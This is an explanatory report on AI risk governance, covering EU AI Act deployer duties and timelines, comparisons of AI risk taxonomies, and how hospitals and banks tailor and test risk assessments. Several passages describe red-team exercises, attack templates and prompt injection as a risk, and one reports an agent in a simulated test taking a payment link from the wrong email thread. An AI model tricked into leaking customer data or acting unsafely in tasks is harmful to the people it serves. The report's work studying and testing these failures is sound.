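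Article 27 requires only some deployers to write their own risk assessment, and only for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. These deployers must all cover the same topics, but with answers specific to their own setting. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to those people, how staff will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong.

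The duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone using AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. This produces some odd results:

| Deployer and system | Fundamental-rights assessment? |
|---|---|
| Public hospital, triage tool under Annex III | Yes |
| Public hospital, triage tool that is high-risk only as a medical device | No |
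| Bank, scoring customers' credit | Yes |
| Ordinary private company, ranking job applicants | No |

These differences don't reflect the size of the risk. A triage tool that makes clinical assessments is, if anything, more dangerous than one that only ranks patients in the queue. Medical-device law gives patients some protection, but hospital staff may still not have considered which groups of patients the tool might disadvantage.

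Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital buys a general office assistant and starts using it to rank emergency patients, the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including risk management under Article 9.

Normally the original provider must then help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But it has no such duty under this rule if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores the restriction could be responsible for assessing a system it knows little about.

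### Why European standards bodies aren't relying on ISO 42001

The Act's requirements are broad, so companies need technical standards to know how to meet them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so the standard's wording has considerable legal weight.

ISO 42001 would suit that role poorly because it lets each organisation define risk. If it gave the same legal presumption, a provider could satisfy Article 9 while measuring risk by its own expected costs. ISO 42001 also applies to an organisation's management system, whereas Article 9 requires a process for each high-risk system. Leone de Castris adds that the methods that make a product work as intended may differ from those that prevent it from harming people. CEN and CENELEC are therefore drafting their own risk management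 standard, with the definitions of risk and harm described earlier.

In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe several ISO standards, including ISO 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, as strong candidates for harmonisation. They used these standards to build a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks while the European standards were unfinished. The European draft makes harmonisation less likely for risk management, although other standards could still adopt ISO's terminology. Golpayegani and colleagues also warn that the terms in the European standards may not fully match those in the Act, so a company could face two definitions of the same word.

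In October 2026 the full set of harmonised standards was still unpublished, although its deadline had passed. According to Orrick, the July amendments also require the Commission to ask for standards that cover the Act and existing product laws together, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two sets.

### When the rules apply

The late standards are one reason why the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union gave the delay as a ground for amending the Act, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The original dates for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027. The main dates are now:

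| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the duty to mark synthetic content for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
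| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules for its type take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. A private company that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it indefinitely without the rules applying, while a competitor that buys a newly launched tool a month later could not. However, an older triage tool used by a public hospital must comply by 2030.

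The classification guidelines are late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, and the European Commission published its draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

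### Does a fixed list date too quickly?

A list of uses can only contain those that legislators thought of. A chatbot that an emergency mental health service uses to sort people by urgency is high-risk. A companion chatbot that the same people talk to every night is not on the list, although some of them may depend on it more. A test based on the severity of possible harm might cover both, but thousands of companies would have to apply it and would probably reach different answers.

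The case for the list is that a company can usually find out in advance whether it must comply, and the answer is the same in every EU country. The Commission must review the list every year and can add a use without new legislation if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider how autonomous the system is, how vulnerable the affected people are, whether they can opt out, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The Commission therefore considers context when it revises the list, and a provider doesn't have to weigh all these factors for each product.

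However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Companion chatbots don't fit neatly into any of them, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act to cover them. Amending the Act can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and it became law the following July. But the Commission's first report on whether new areas are needed is not due until August 2028.

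The two defences of the list also conflict, because the more readily the EU updates it, the less certainty the list offers. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that amendments meant to keep the Act up to date leave companies unsure what the law will require and what records to keep.

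## How far do existing lists of AI risks agree?

EU legislators could impose a single list of high-risk uses, but nobody has similar authority over the many lists of AI risks that researchers, companies and governments have written. If those lists mostly included the same risks, a common one would be easy to put together.

The largest comparison of existing AI risk lists is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run from MIT. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

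In an earlier count, the average framework mentioned only about a third of the kinds of risk in the database. But this exaggerates the disagreement between frameworks, because many had different purposes and were not meant to cover every risk.

### How the team built the Repository

The preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) describes the method. In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. The searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Software ranked the articles by likely relevance, and the researchers screened 7,945 before they stopped finding relevant ones. They assessed 91 in full and kept 43 documents. Later updates raised the total to 74.

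The Repository leaves out documents that cover only one sector, place or category of risk, and documents that aren't in English. These rules would exclude the financial services taxonomy described earlier. Readers can therefore use the Repository to see how far general lists agree, but not what tailored lists add.

The researchers copied each risk into the database in its authors' own words. They then needed two taxonomies, because some lists describe how risks arise and others describe the resulting hazards and harms. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, which the team divides into 24 subdomains:

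| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Frameworks that mention the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 76% |
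| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 75% |

The team based its domains on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It sorted as many risks as possible into that taxonomy, then changed the categories to fit the rest. It added categories for attacks on AI systems, safety failures and competition between developers, which the original lacked. This was quicker than starting afresh, but it means that one existing list influenced the categories used to compare all the others.

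### How much the lists cover

According to the preprint, the database contained 65 frameworks and 1,612 risks by March 2025, and the average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%). The average was similar in the 2024 version, at 34% of 23 subdomains, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

Frameworks appear to agree much more when the categories are broader. The average framework covers 66% of the seven domains, twice the share of subdomains it covers. A hospital and a bank could both list "privacy and security" while one considers only leaked records and the other only hackers.

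Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks: unfair discrimination (63%), loss of privacy (59%), cyberattacks and weapons (57%), lack of capability or robustness (56%), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (51%). So even the most common one is missing from more than a third of the lists. These are the least common:

| Subdomain | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |
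| Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact | 5% |
| Loss of a shared view of reality | 16% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |

The most complete framework, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), covers 20 subdomains. The preprint gives 19 because its totals leave out multi-agent risks. The framework omits unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared view of reality, the devaluation of human work and creativity, and AI welfare. Unequal performance could matter a great deal to a hospital whose assistant works less well for patients who speak a minority language, and Weidinger's much shorter list includes it. The longest list therefore doesn't necessarily contain everything in the shorter ones.

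### What governance documents neglect

The MIT team has also worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to see which risks appear in laws and policies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, updated in April 2026, covers more than 1,000 documents from CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. A language model rated how well each document covers each of the 24 risks.

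According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the subdomains covered by the most documents are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered by the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, power centralisation, and environmental harm.

Researchers also rarely list AI welfare or multi-agent risks, so lawmakers may not have heard much about them. That explanation doesn't work for power centralisation and environmental harm, which appear in about 40% of the Repository's frameworks. The MIT team suggests that coverage may depend on how easily a risk fits existing regulatory concepts. Privacy fits well, since many countries already have privacy laws.

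The archive contains only documents that directly address AI, so laws that don't mention AI may still cover the neglected risks. For example, an ordinary pollution law may apply to a data centre, and competition law to a dominant AI company.

Most of the documents are also from the United States, and many are proposals that may never become law, so the map is better evidence of what American lawmakers write about than of what companies must do.

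The ratings are approximate. When a document uses the language of governance, the language model tends to report coverage that isn't there. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier *AI Governance Map* page told readers to disregard the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the category. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot project compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. A fuller validation is still under way.

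*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a smaller exercise with broadly similar results. It scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 if an instrument did not address the risk to 3 if it had both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. These are one person's scores, but they take account of whether provisions can be enforced, which the MIT map largely does not.

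### AIR 2024, an earlier attempt at a single list

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), tried to unify the lists of risks that governments and companies use. It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. Most of the company policies set out what customers may not do with a model. The team read all the policies line by line, without help from language models, and grouped the risks into 314 detailed categories. It then grouped these into 45 broader categories, those into 16, and those into four.

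In the Repository's coverage table, AIR 2024 covers 11 of the 24 subdomains and the NIST profile covers 10, even though AIR 2024 has 314 categories and NIST lists only 12 generative AI risks. AIR 2024 has no mark in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, probably because of its sources. A rule telling customers not to write malware is unlikely to cover the risk that the model fails on its own. AIR 2024 also excluded the policies in which developers explain how they test models for dangerous capabilities.

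Zeng and colleagues had to merge similar but not identical rules to build their single list, AIR 2024. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited misleading claims of expertise and the unlicensed practice of any profession. AIR 2024 puts both rules in its category for advice in heavily regulated industries.

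That heading is sensible, but a bank could not use it to find out what it may do. If a qualified adviser reviews everything the bank's assistant tells customers about investments, the bank meets OpenAI's condition. The bank would still have to work out whether the assistant counts as practising a profession without a licence under Google's rule.

### One risk in three taxonomies

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, published a taxonomy in July 2026 that is designed for testing. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that almost all existing taxonomies name risks without showing how to measure them. Theirs has 70 subcategories and matches them to 18 other frameworks. (The section on combining a common core with local tailoring discusses machine-readable versions of such crosswalks.)

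We can compare this taxonomy with the other two using the bank's risk from the first section: "The assistant shows one customer's account details to another."

| Taxonomy | Closest category | What else the taxonomy records |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Repository | Compromise of privacy | The cause: an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment |
| AIR 2024 | Disclosure of personal information | Which governments and companies restrict it |
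| Eticas | Leakage of sensitive information | How the details got out, and how to test for it |

The three lists agree on the basic risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their category an exact match for the other two, although they made the comparison themselves. They find only a narrow match with the EU AI Act, in an article about attacks on confidentiality, which might not include accidental leaks.

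The taxonomies start to diverge if the facts change slightly, for example if a criminal tricks the assistant into revealing the details. In the Repository, the cause becomes a human acting intentionally. The coder must also choose between "compromise of privacy" and "attacks on AI systems", because each risk goes into only one subdomain and the definition of the second includes privacy breaches. In Eticas's taxonomy, the risk is still a leak, whoever caused it.

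Eticas puts more weight on where the details came from. It uses "disclosure" when someone entered them into the conversation and the assistant later revealed them, and "memorisation" when the model learned them in training. Eticas also lists "cross-customer contamination", which sounds closest to the bank's case, but has not yet developed a test for it. The bank could therefore find its risk in all three taxonomies and still not know how to measure it.

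Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the whole process for disclosure, using published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The test measures how often the model reveals an email address that it has seen in its prompt. It did so 0% of the time when the prompt contained no example of the model revealing an address, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. These rates score 1, 4 and 5 on Eticas's severity scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The grade depends on the worst score, so the model gets an E, the lowest.

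Memorisation has a stricter severity scale than disclosure. It reaches the top severity at a rate of 30%, rather than 60%, because people whose details were in the training data do not know they are exposed. The Repository puts both in the same subdomain, which is good enough for finding papers about privacy but would hide a difference that an auditor needs.

This example shows that many organisations can use the same name and test for a risk but accept different results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that a single leak may deserve a higher severity in a regulated setting, whatever the rate. This would probably apply to a hospital's patient records. However, they describe their thresholds as a first attempt and have published them in full only for this risk. Eticas keeps the rest for its own audits, so other auditors can adopt its names for risks but cannot reproduce most of its grades.

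### What the counts prove

The most frequently listed risks are not necessarily the most important ones. In the Repository, exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of all listed risks and power centralisation for 4%, but more frameworks mention power centralisation (41%, compared with 33%). Frameworks that cover toxic content tend to divide it into many types, such as hate speech, violence and pornography, and each type adds to the count.

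The total of 1,725 has the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) shows that 13 frameworks added in December 2024 contributed about 300 new categories, while nine added the following April contributed about 600. The risks from AI are unlikely to have grown enough in four months to explain the difference.

Counting frameworks avoids this problem, but a risk can still be serious and rarely mentioned. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the Repository's 24 subdomains by the severity of the harm they might cause over five years. Competitive dynamics tied for first place, with an average of 3.49 out of 5, although only 21% of frameworks mention it. The table compares the three kinds of evidence for some of the risks:

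| Risk | Frameworks that mention it | Coverage in governance documents | In the experts' top five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Among the five highest | No |
| Attacks on AI systems | 37% | Among the five highest | No |
| Power centralisation | 41% | Among the five lowest | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | In between | Yes |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | Among the five lowest | No |

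The experts' ratings are opinions, and the severity scale puts very different harms at the same level. For example, "catastrophic" starts at either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The ratings can't prove that competitive dynamics is the worst risk, but they show that many specialists worry about a risk most lists omit.

The counts also depend on who codes the risks. One researcher coded each risk in the Repository and discussed it with the team where necessary. The preprint reports how often two people agreed on which documents to include, but not how often they would have put a risk in the same subdomain.

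Some risks were hard to classify. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly count as either "cyberattacks and weapons" or "dangerous capabilities". Similarly, the NIST profile includes information security among its 12 risks, but the coverage table doesn't mark the profile as covering attacks on AI systems. The coder may have put that entry under cyberattacks instead. Another coder might have counted it as attacks on AI systems, which would have raised NIST's score from 10 to 11.

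A few changes of that kind would not raise the average from 8 subdomains to 20, so they don't explain why it is low. But small differences between frameworks, or between subdomains with similar percentages, don't mean much.

### Wording, purpose and real disagreement

Some of the apparent disagreement is only in wording. "Data privacy" in the NIST profile and "compromise of privacy" in the Repository largely concern the same events, and a crosswalk can connect them. A shared vocabulary would resolve such differences with little effort.

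Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in purpose. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) covers only two subdomains, one on dangerous capabilities and one on cyberattacks and weapons, because it is about testing models for extreme risks. Shevlane and colleagues may well agree that biased hiring tools are harmful. The Repository also combines lists about chatbots with lists about hypothetical systems as capable as humans, and 26 of its 65 documents don't define what kind of AI they cover. A low score is a reason not to use a narrow list alone, but it doesn't show that anyone rejected the risks missing from the list.

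Lists would still differ even if everyone used the same words and tried to cover everything, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. Chinese rules treat "subverting state power" as a risk that AI companies must prevent, while Zeng and colleagues regard some of the resulting restrictions as censorship. They point out that covering more categories isn't always better. Of the companies they studied, DeepSeek had policies covering the most categories, partly because it has to satisfy Chinese regulators. The White House's instruction to remove misinformation from the NIST framework reflects a similar dispute over what belongs on a list.

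Whether AI welfare belongs on a list of AI risks depends on whether AI systems can suffer, so the answer should be the same for every list. The 272 experts struggled to rate this risk because the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and several said their scores reflected this difficulty more than any view about the risk's importance.

People may also disagree about causes. The Repository's frameworks attribute 58% of privacy risks to AI systems and 27% to humans, with the rest unclear. Some of these entries describe different events, such as a model leaking its training data and a criminal extracting it. But two lists may also attribute the same leak to different causes, one to the model and the other to the company that trained it on private records. These explanations suggest different remedies, such as a better filter for the model or less data collection by the company.

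Differing definitions of risk are a less visible source of disagreement. Only eight of the 65 documents define risk explicitly. One uses the organisational definition, "the impact of uncertainty on objectives". Six combine the likelihood of an event or harm with its severity or consequences, and one multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Two documents that don't define risk could both list "loss of privacy", one referring to the harm to patients and the other to the hospital's fine, and the Repository would count that as agreement.

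## How does a deployer tailor a risk assessment, and what does that find?

A hospital could copy all 24 of the MIT Repository's subdomains and still not know which ones deserve its staff's time. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that taxonomies in general define risks well enough but give little help in choosing the relevant ones. Invented facts may do no harm in a brainstorming session but could be expensive in a contract summary.

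A deployer tailors a risk assessment by describing the AI system's intended use, adapting a general list of risks to that use, deciding for itself which risks matter most, and then testing the finished application.

### Describing the use and its limits

Suppose the hospital decides to let patients message its assistant, which only nurses have used so far. The assistant will answer routine questions and pass anything urgent to a nurse. The model hasn't changed, but the new users are untrained, possibly frightened, and sometimes writing on behalf of a child or parent, so the hospital's earlier assessment is of little use for them.

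In the approach that Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars, the description of a system's working conditions is called its "operational design domain". A car's domain might include motorways in clear weather but not city streets or storms. Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories, and assessors must consider all of them, even those that don't look like a source of risk. The answers in this table are illustrative:

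| Category | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Answering patients' routine questions and passing on urgent messages | Answering customers' questions about fees, loans and investments |
| People involved | Patients, relatives who write for them, nurses | Customers, complaints staff |
| Routes by which harm could arise | Typed messages, links to patient records | Typed messages, links to account data |
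| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy | Age, disability, language |
| Assets | Patient records, nurses' time | Account data, customers' money |

Khlaaf also wants assessors to specify what any human overseer is there to do, such as correct mistakes, slow the process down or take responsibility. In the hospital's case, a nurse who reads only the messages the assistant passes on can't correct the mistake when it fails to pass one on.

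When a general-purpose model serves several domains, Khlaaf asks for a separate assessment of each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because the hospital can't stop a patient from mentioning chest pain in a message about parking, although it can declare that its assistant is only for routine questions. So the assessment also has to cover foreseeable messages outside the stated limits, and the hospital must decide how the assistant should handle them.

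Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM describe a system in six parts: the broad field of use, the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt. They ask which risks each part contributes. A deployer can reuse some of this work when the use changes, because a model that tends to invent facts will still have that tendency. The hospital and the bank could therefore share their findings about the model and separately assess the parts that differ.

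To show how this might work, they took five risks from IBM's own catalogue, including invented facts, toxic output and prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives. A panel of five researchers wrote 14 conditions under which one of these risks might apply. The team turned the conditions into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires:

- The person who wants the system describes the problem, the expected users and the people it could affect, including those who never use it.
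- A data scientist looks in the developer's documents and public test results for evidence about the model.
- Once the use and the model are both settled, someone checks that the model's licence permits the use.

Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in a visitor centre at a tourist attraction. Members of the public can type to it and see its replies, and some of them may be malicious, so the assessment flags prompt injection as a potential risk. If the developer hasn't documented whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, the assessment would also flag toxic output, since nothing suggests that the risk is absent. A reviewer then decides which of the flagged risks are relevant.

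### From a general list to a local one

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) explains how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, wrote its own risk taxonomy for chatbots. The paper recommends starting with general sources such as the MIT Repository, the NIST framework and any laws that apply. The organisation then works out how each risk would appear in its own setting and whether it could accept that. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry much about hateful content, but a wrong technical figure could be dangerous. The priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. Finally, the legal, product, technical and compliance teams check the list for gaps.

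GovTech has three main categories. "Undesirable content" is familiar. "Specialised advice" gets extra weight because people may trust a government chatbot more than they should. "Political content" is included because a public agency has to appear neutral, which would matter much less to a furniture shop.

Goh and colleagues advise splitting a risk category only if the parts need different remedies. They divided specialised advice into medical, financial and legal advice so that each team could run only the tests its chatbot needs. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical topics, so its team would skip the medical tests. They also divided hateful content by severity, because a team might warn a user for discriminatory language but ban a user for outright hate speech.

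Similarly, the hospital could split the NIST profile's "confabulation" into two entries, wrong drug doses and wrong advice about whether to see a doctor, because a pharmacist can check the first and a nurse the second. It would add "missed emergency", which none of the profile's 12 risk names directly describes. The bank would add "wrong answer about fees".

Dropping categories is riskier than adding them, since nobody tests for a risk that is no longer on the list. Goh and colleagues recommend leaving out existential risk because a chatbot team can do little about it and has more urgent harms to address. Piorkowski and colleagues set aside effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these don't belong to any one part of the system, though they warn that a full assessment would need to include them. Both decisions are reasonable for a chatbot team, but if every deployer makes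 them, someone else has to assess those risks.

### Weighting the risks: a worked example

Khlaaf treats estimating the likelihood of an AI hazard as an open problem, and Piorkowski and colleagues leave ranking risks out of their design. A deployer can still learn a lot from simple arithmetic. In the illustrative figures below, each assistant receives 50,000 messages a year and makes a mistake on 5% of the ones that matter.

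| | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Messages that matter | 2% describe an emergency: 1,000 | 20% ask about fees: 10,000 |
| Mistakes at a 5% error rate | 50 missed emergencies | 500 wrong answers |
| Cost | Some patients get help too late | About £7,500, at £15 each |

The bank's assistant makes ten times as many mistakes as the hospital's, but the bank could refund every affected customer for £7,500 a year. The hospital's assistant would miss 50 emergencies a year, and if one in ten of those led to serious harm, five people a year would be seriously harmed. To miss only one emergency a year, it would need an error rate of 0.1%, fifty times lower than the bank's 5%.

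The model's developer might be able to estimate the 5%, but it cannot know the 2% or the 20%, which depend on who writes to each organisation and why. If 4% of the hospital's messages described emergencies, the number missed would double to 100 without any change in the model. This is the strongest reason to assess the size of a risk locally, even when everyone uses the same name for it.

The figures also affect how each organisation should test. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 1,000 of the bank's messages would contain about 200 fee questions and ten wrong answers, which would be hard to miss. A hospital sample of the same size would contain only about 20 emergencies, and there is a 36% chance that the assistant would handle them all correctly and the hospital would see no problem. The hospital therefore needs to collect emergency messages deliberately. A set of 600 would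 produce about 30 mistakes, enough to look for a pattern.

### Testing the application as well as the model

Besides the model, a deployer's application usually has standing instructions, often called a system prompt, and perhaps filters and a collection of documents for the model to consult. Goh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small changes to the system prompt, or further training on ordinary, harmless data, made a model less safe.

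Deployers test an application as a black box, sending it messages and judging only the replies. The test messages should resemble what real users write, cover one risk at a time, reflect local language and law, and range from simple requests to elaborate attacks. The score is the proportion of safe replies.

Judging the replies also requires knowledge of the specific deployment. If a customer tells a refund chatbot about thoughts of self-harm, a general safety filter might pass a kind and sensible answer, even though the company wants its chatbot to decline such conversations. GovTech therefore counts refusals in some cases, using a language model to identify them. Goh and colleagues recommend checking any such model's judgments against human ratings.

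GovTech tried the method on two public chatbots before their release, using 1,600 basic messages and 33,600 harder ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The chatbots' replies differed noticeably because of their set-ups and contexts, and the tests revealed problems that the teams could fix before launch. But Goh and colleagues give no failure rates and don't compare the results with tests of the underlying models, so the pilot shows that the method is workable but not how much it adds.

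*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) more directly compares how the same models respond to harmful requests with and without access to retrieved documents, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation. Many requests that a model answered unsafely on its own also got unsafe answers with retrieval. Retrieval also led to unsafe answers to requests that the model had handled safely on its own, and a test of the model alone would have missed these failures.

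However, the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same, and the researchers conclude that the safest model without documents is likely to be the safest with them. The hospital could reasonably use a developer's published results to choose a model, but it would still need its own tests to measure how often that model fails once connected to the hospital's documents.

Existing tests may also miss failures in systems that act, such as an assistant that reads email and makes payments. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated new tests for five models in five simulated settings and measured an "uncovered rate", which reflects the unsafe behaviour that existing tests hadn't covered. In one case an agent replied to the correct email thread but took the payment link from a different one. These are some of the rates:

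| Model | Health | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 33.4 | 19.8 |
| Deepseek-R1 | 36.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.8 | 37.2 |

All five models had a higher rate in the health setting than in the bank. These were simulations, and stronger models have since appeared, so the rates are a poor guide to a hospital's risk today. But the consistent gap suggests that the hospital shouldn't assume a test suite that works well for the bank will cover its own system equally well.

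The largest set of results from finance concerns filters, separate programs that flag unsafe messages going into or out of an AI system. For *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, a team mostly from Bloomberg held four events where people tried to make real financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled almost every message against the team's finance taxonomy. The labelled data contained 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe.

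The team then ran four general-purpose filters on the messages. With default settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of the unsafe outputs, partly because they weren't designed to detect market abuse or investment advice. The team then rewrote the filters' instructions to describe the finance categories. The best filter now caught 35% of the unsafe inputs, but it also flagged about a third of 649 ordinary business questions, which would make it hard for a bank to use.

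The filters also did badly on risks they were built to detect, such as violence, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3's published score on its own test data was 0.94, where 1 means it catches every unsafe message and flags no safe ones. It scored 0.34 on the finance team's messages in the corresponding category. The team concedes that the definitions differ a little but doesn't think this explains most of the drop. A bank that adopted both the general list and the general filter could therefore believe it had covered violence and self-harm when it mostly hadn't.

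This experiment compares filters across settings and doesn't test whether a model is safer alone or inside an application. It also dates from April 2025, and newer filters may do better. A bank can check that by running them on its own messages.

### What sector frameworks add

A sector framework does some of the tailoring once for a whole industry. The Bloomberg team's taxonomy has 14 categories, several of which wouldn't fit on a general list. Under "Financial Services Impartiality", an assistant shouldn't recommend buying a particular share, even if the recommendation is good. The general standard from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI tests, accepts specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer. That may be enough for a general chatbot, but a disclaimer doesn't exempt an investment firm from rules about what it may recommend to whom.

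The taxonomy still leaves each firm to fill in two placeholder categories, "Jurisdiction-Specific Risk" and "Product-Specific Risk". It covers only investment management and capital markets, and its authors note that banks and insurers may need something different.

The US Treasury's framework for finance, released on 19 February 2026 according to the law firm Lowenstein (2026), adds procedural detail. It has 230 control objectives, which state what a firm should achieve in areas such as data, testing and suppliers. More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it. The consultancy KPMG describes the objectives as an extension of NIST's functions, categories and subcategories, so a bank that already uses the NIST framework can keep its structure. The NIST framework has 72 subcategories, so the Treasury's has about three objectives for each.

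Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, set broader expectations in its final guidelines of 7 October 2026, which cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms must assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them throughout a system's life, but can tailor their approach to their own risk profile. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies build or run for them.

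The rules on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The central bank published a practical toolkit for firms in March 2026. It wrote the toolkit with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

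In health, the Joint Commission's guidance for US hospitals mostly adds procedures rather than new names for risks. One step that the *JAMA* commentary drew from the guidance is testing on local data. The worked example shows why this is useful, because a hospital can't learn from a vendor's results how many of its own patients write in about emergencies.

### When assessors disagree

Two careful people can follow the same procedure and reach different answers. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this happens. They had a language model list people with a stake in three AI systems, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for a medical one. A tool based on language models then judged which risks in IBM's catalogue applied from each person's point of view. They counted a conflict whenever the tool's answers about a risk differed between any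 two points of view.

Conflicts arose over 20 of 30 risks (67%) for a fraud-detection system, 14 of 25 (56%) for a self-driving car and 10 of 47 (21%) for a medical diagnosis assistant. No real surgeons or patients took part, so these figures describe a language model's predictions of how people would disagree.

The counting method also raises the rates. If nine assessors each had an independent 5% chance of disagreeing with the common view, at least one would disagree on 37% of the risks. The researchers also attributed a risk to a viewpoint only if the tool named it consistently across several rewordings of the same description, so some conflicts may reflect sensitivity to wording.

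The study is more useful for identifying possible kinds of disagreement. Yadav and colleagues give the example of one person who sees no risk because a human reviews every decision, and another who sees a risk despite the review. A hospital could settle much of that argument by measuring how often its nurses catch the assistant's mistakes, which would be more productive than averaging the two opinions.

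In the medical case, the simulated patients and family members were among those who marked more items as risks. If real patients and relatives do the same, a hospital that leaves them out will get a more reassuring list. Goh and colleagues recommend consulting the legal, product, technical and compliance teams, none of which represents the people who use the chatbot. Adding a few patients would be an easy improvement, although it would probably produce more disagreement.

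### Do organisations underrate their own risks?

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how a team typically scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, largely by intuition. People tend to be too optimistic and to stick to their first estimate. The team also has an incentive to give low scores, because a high score may delay the launch or require spending on safeguards.

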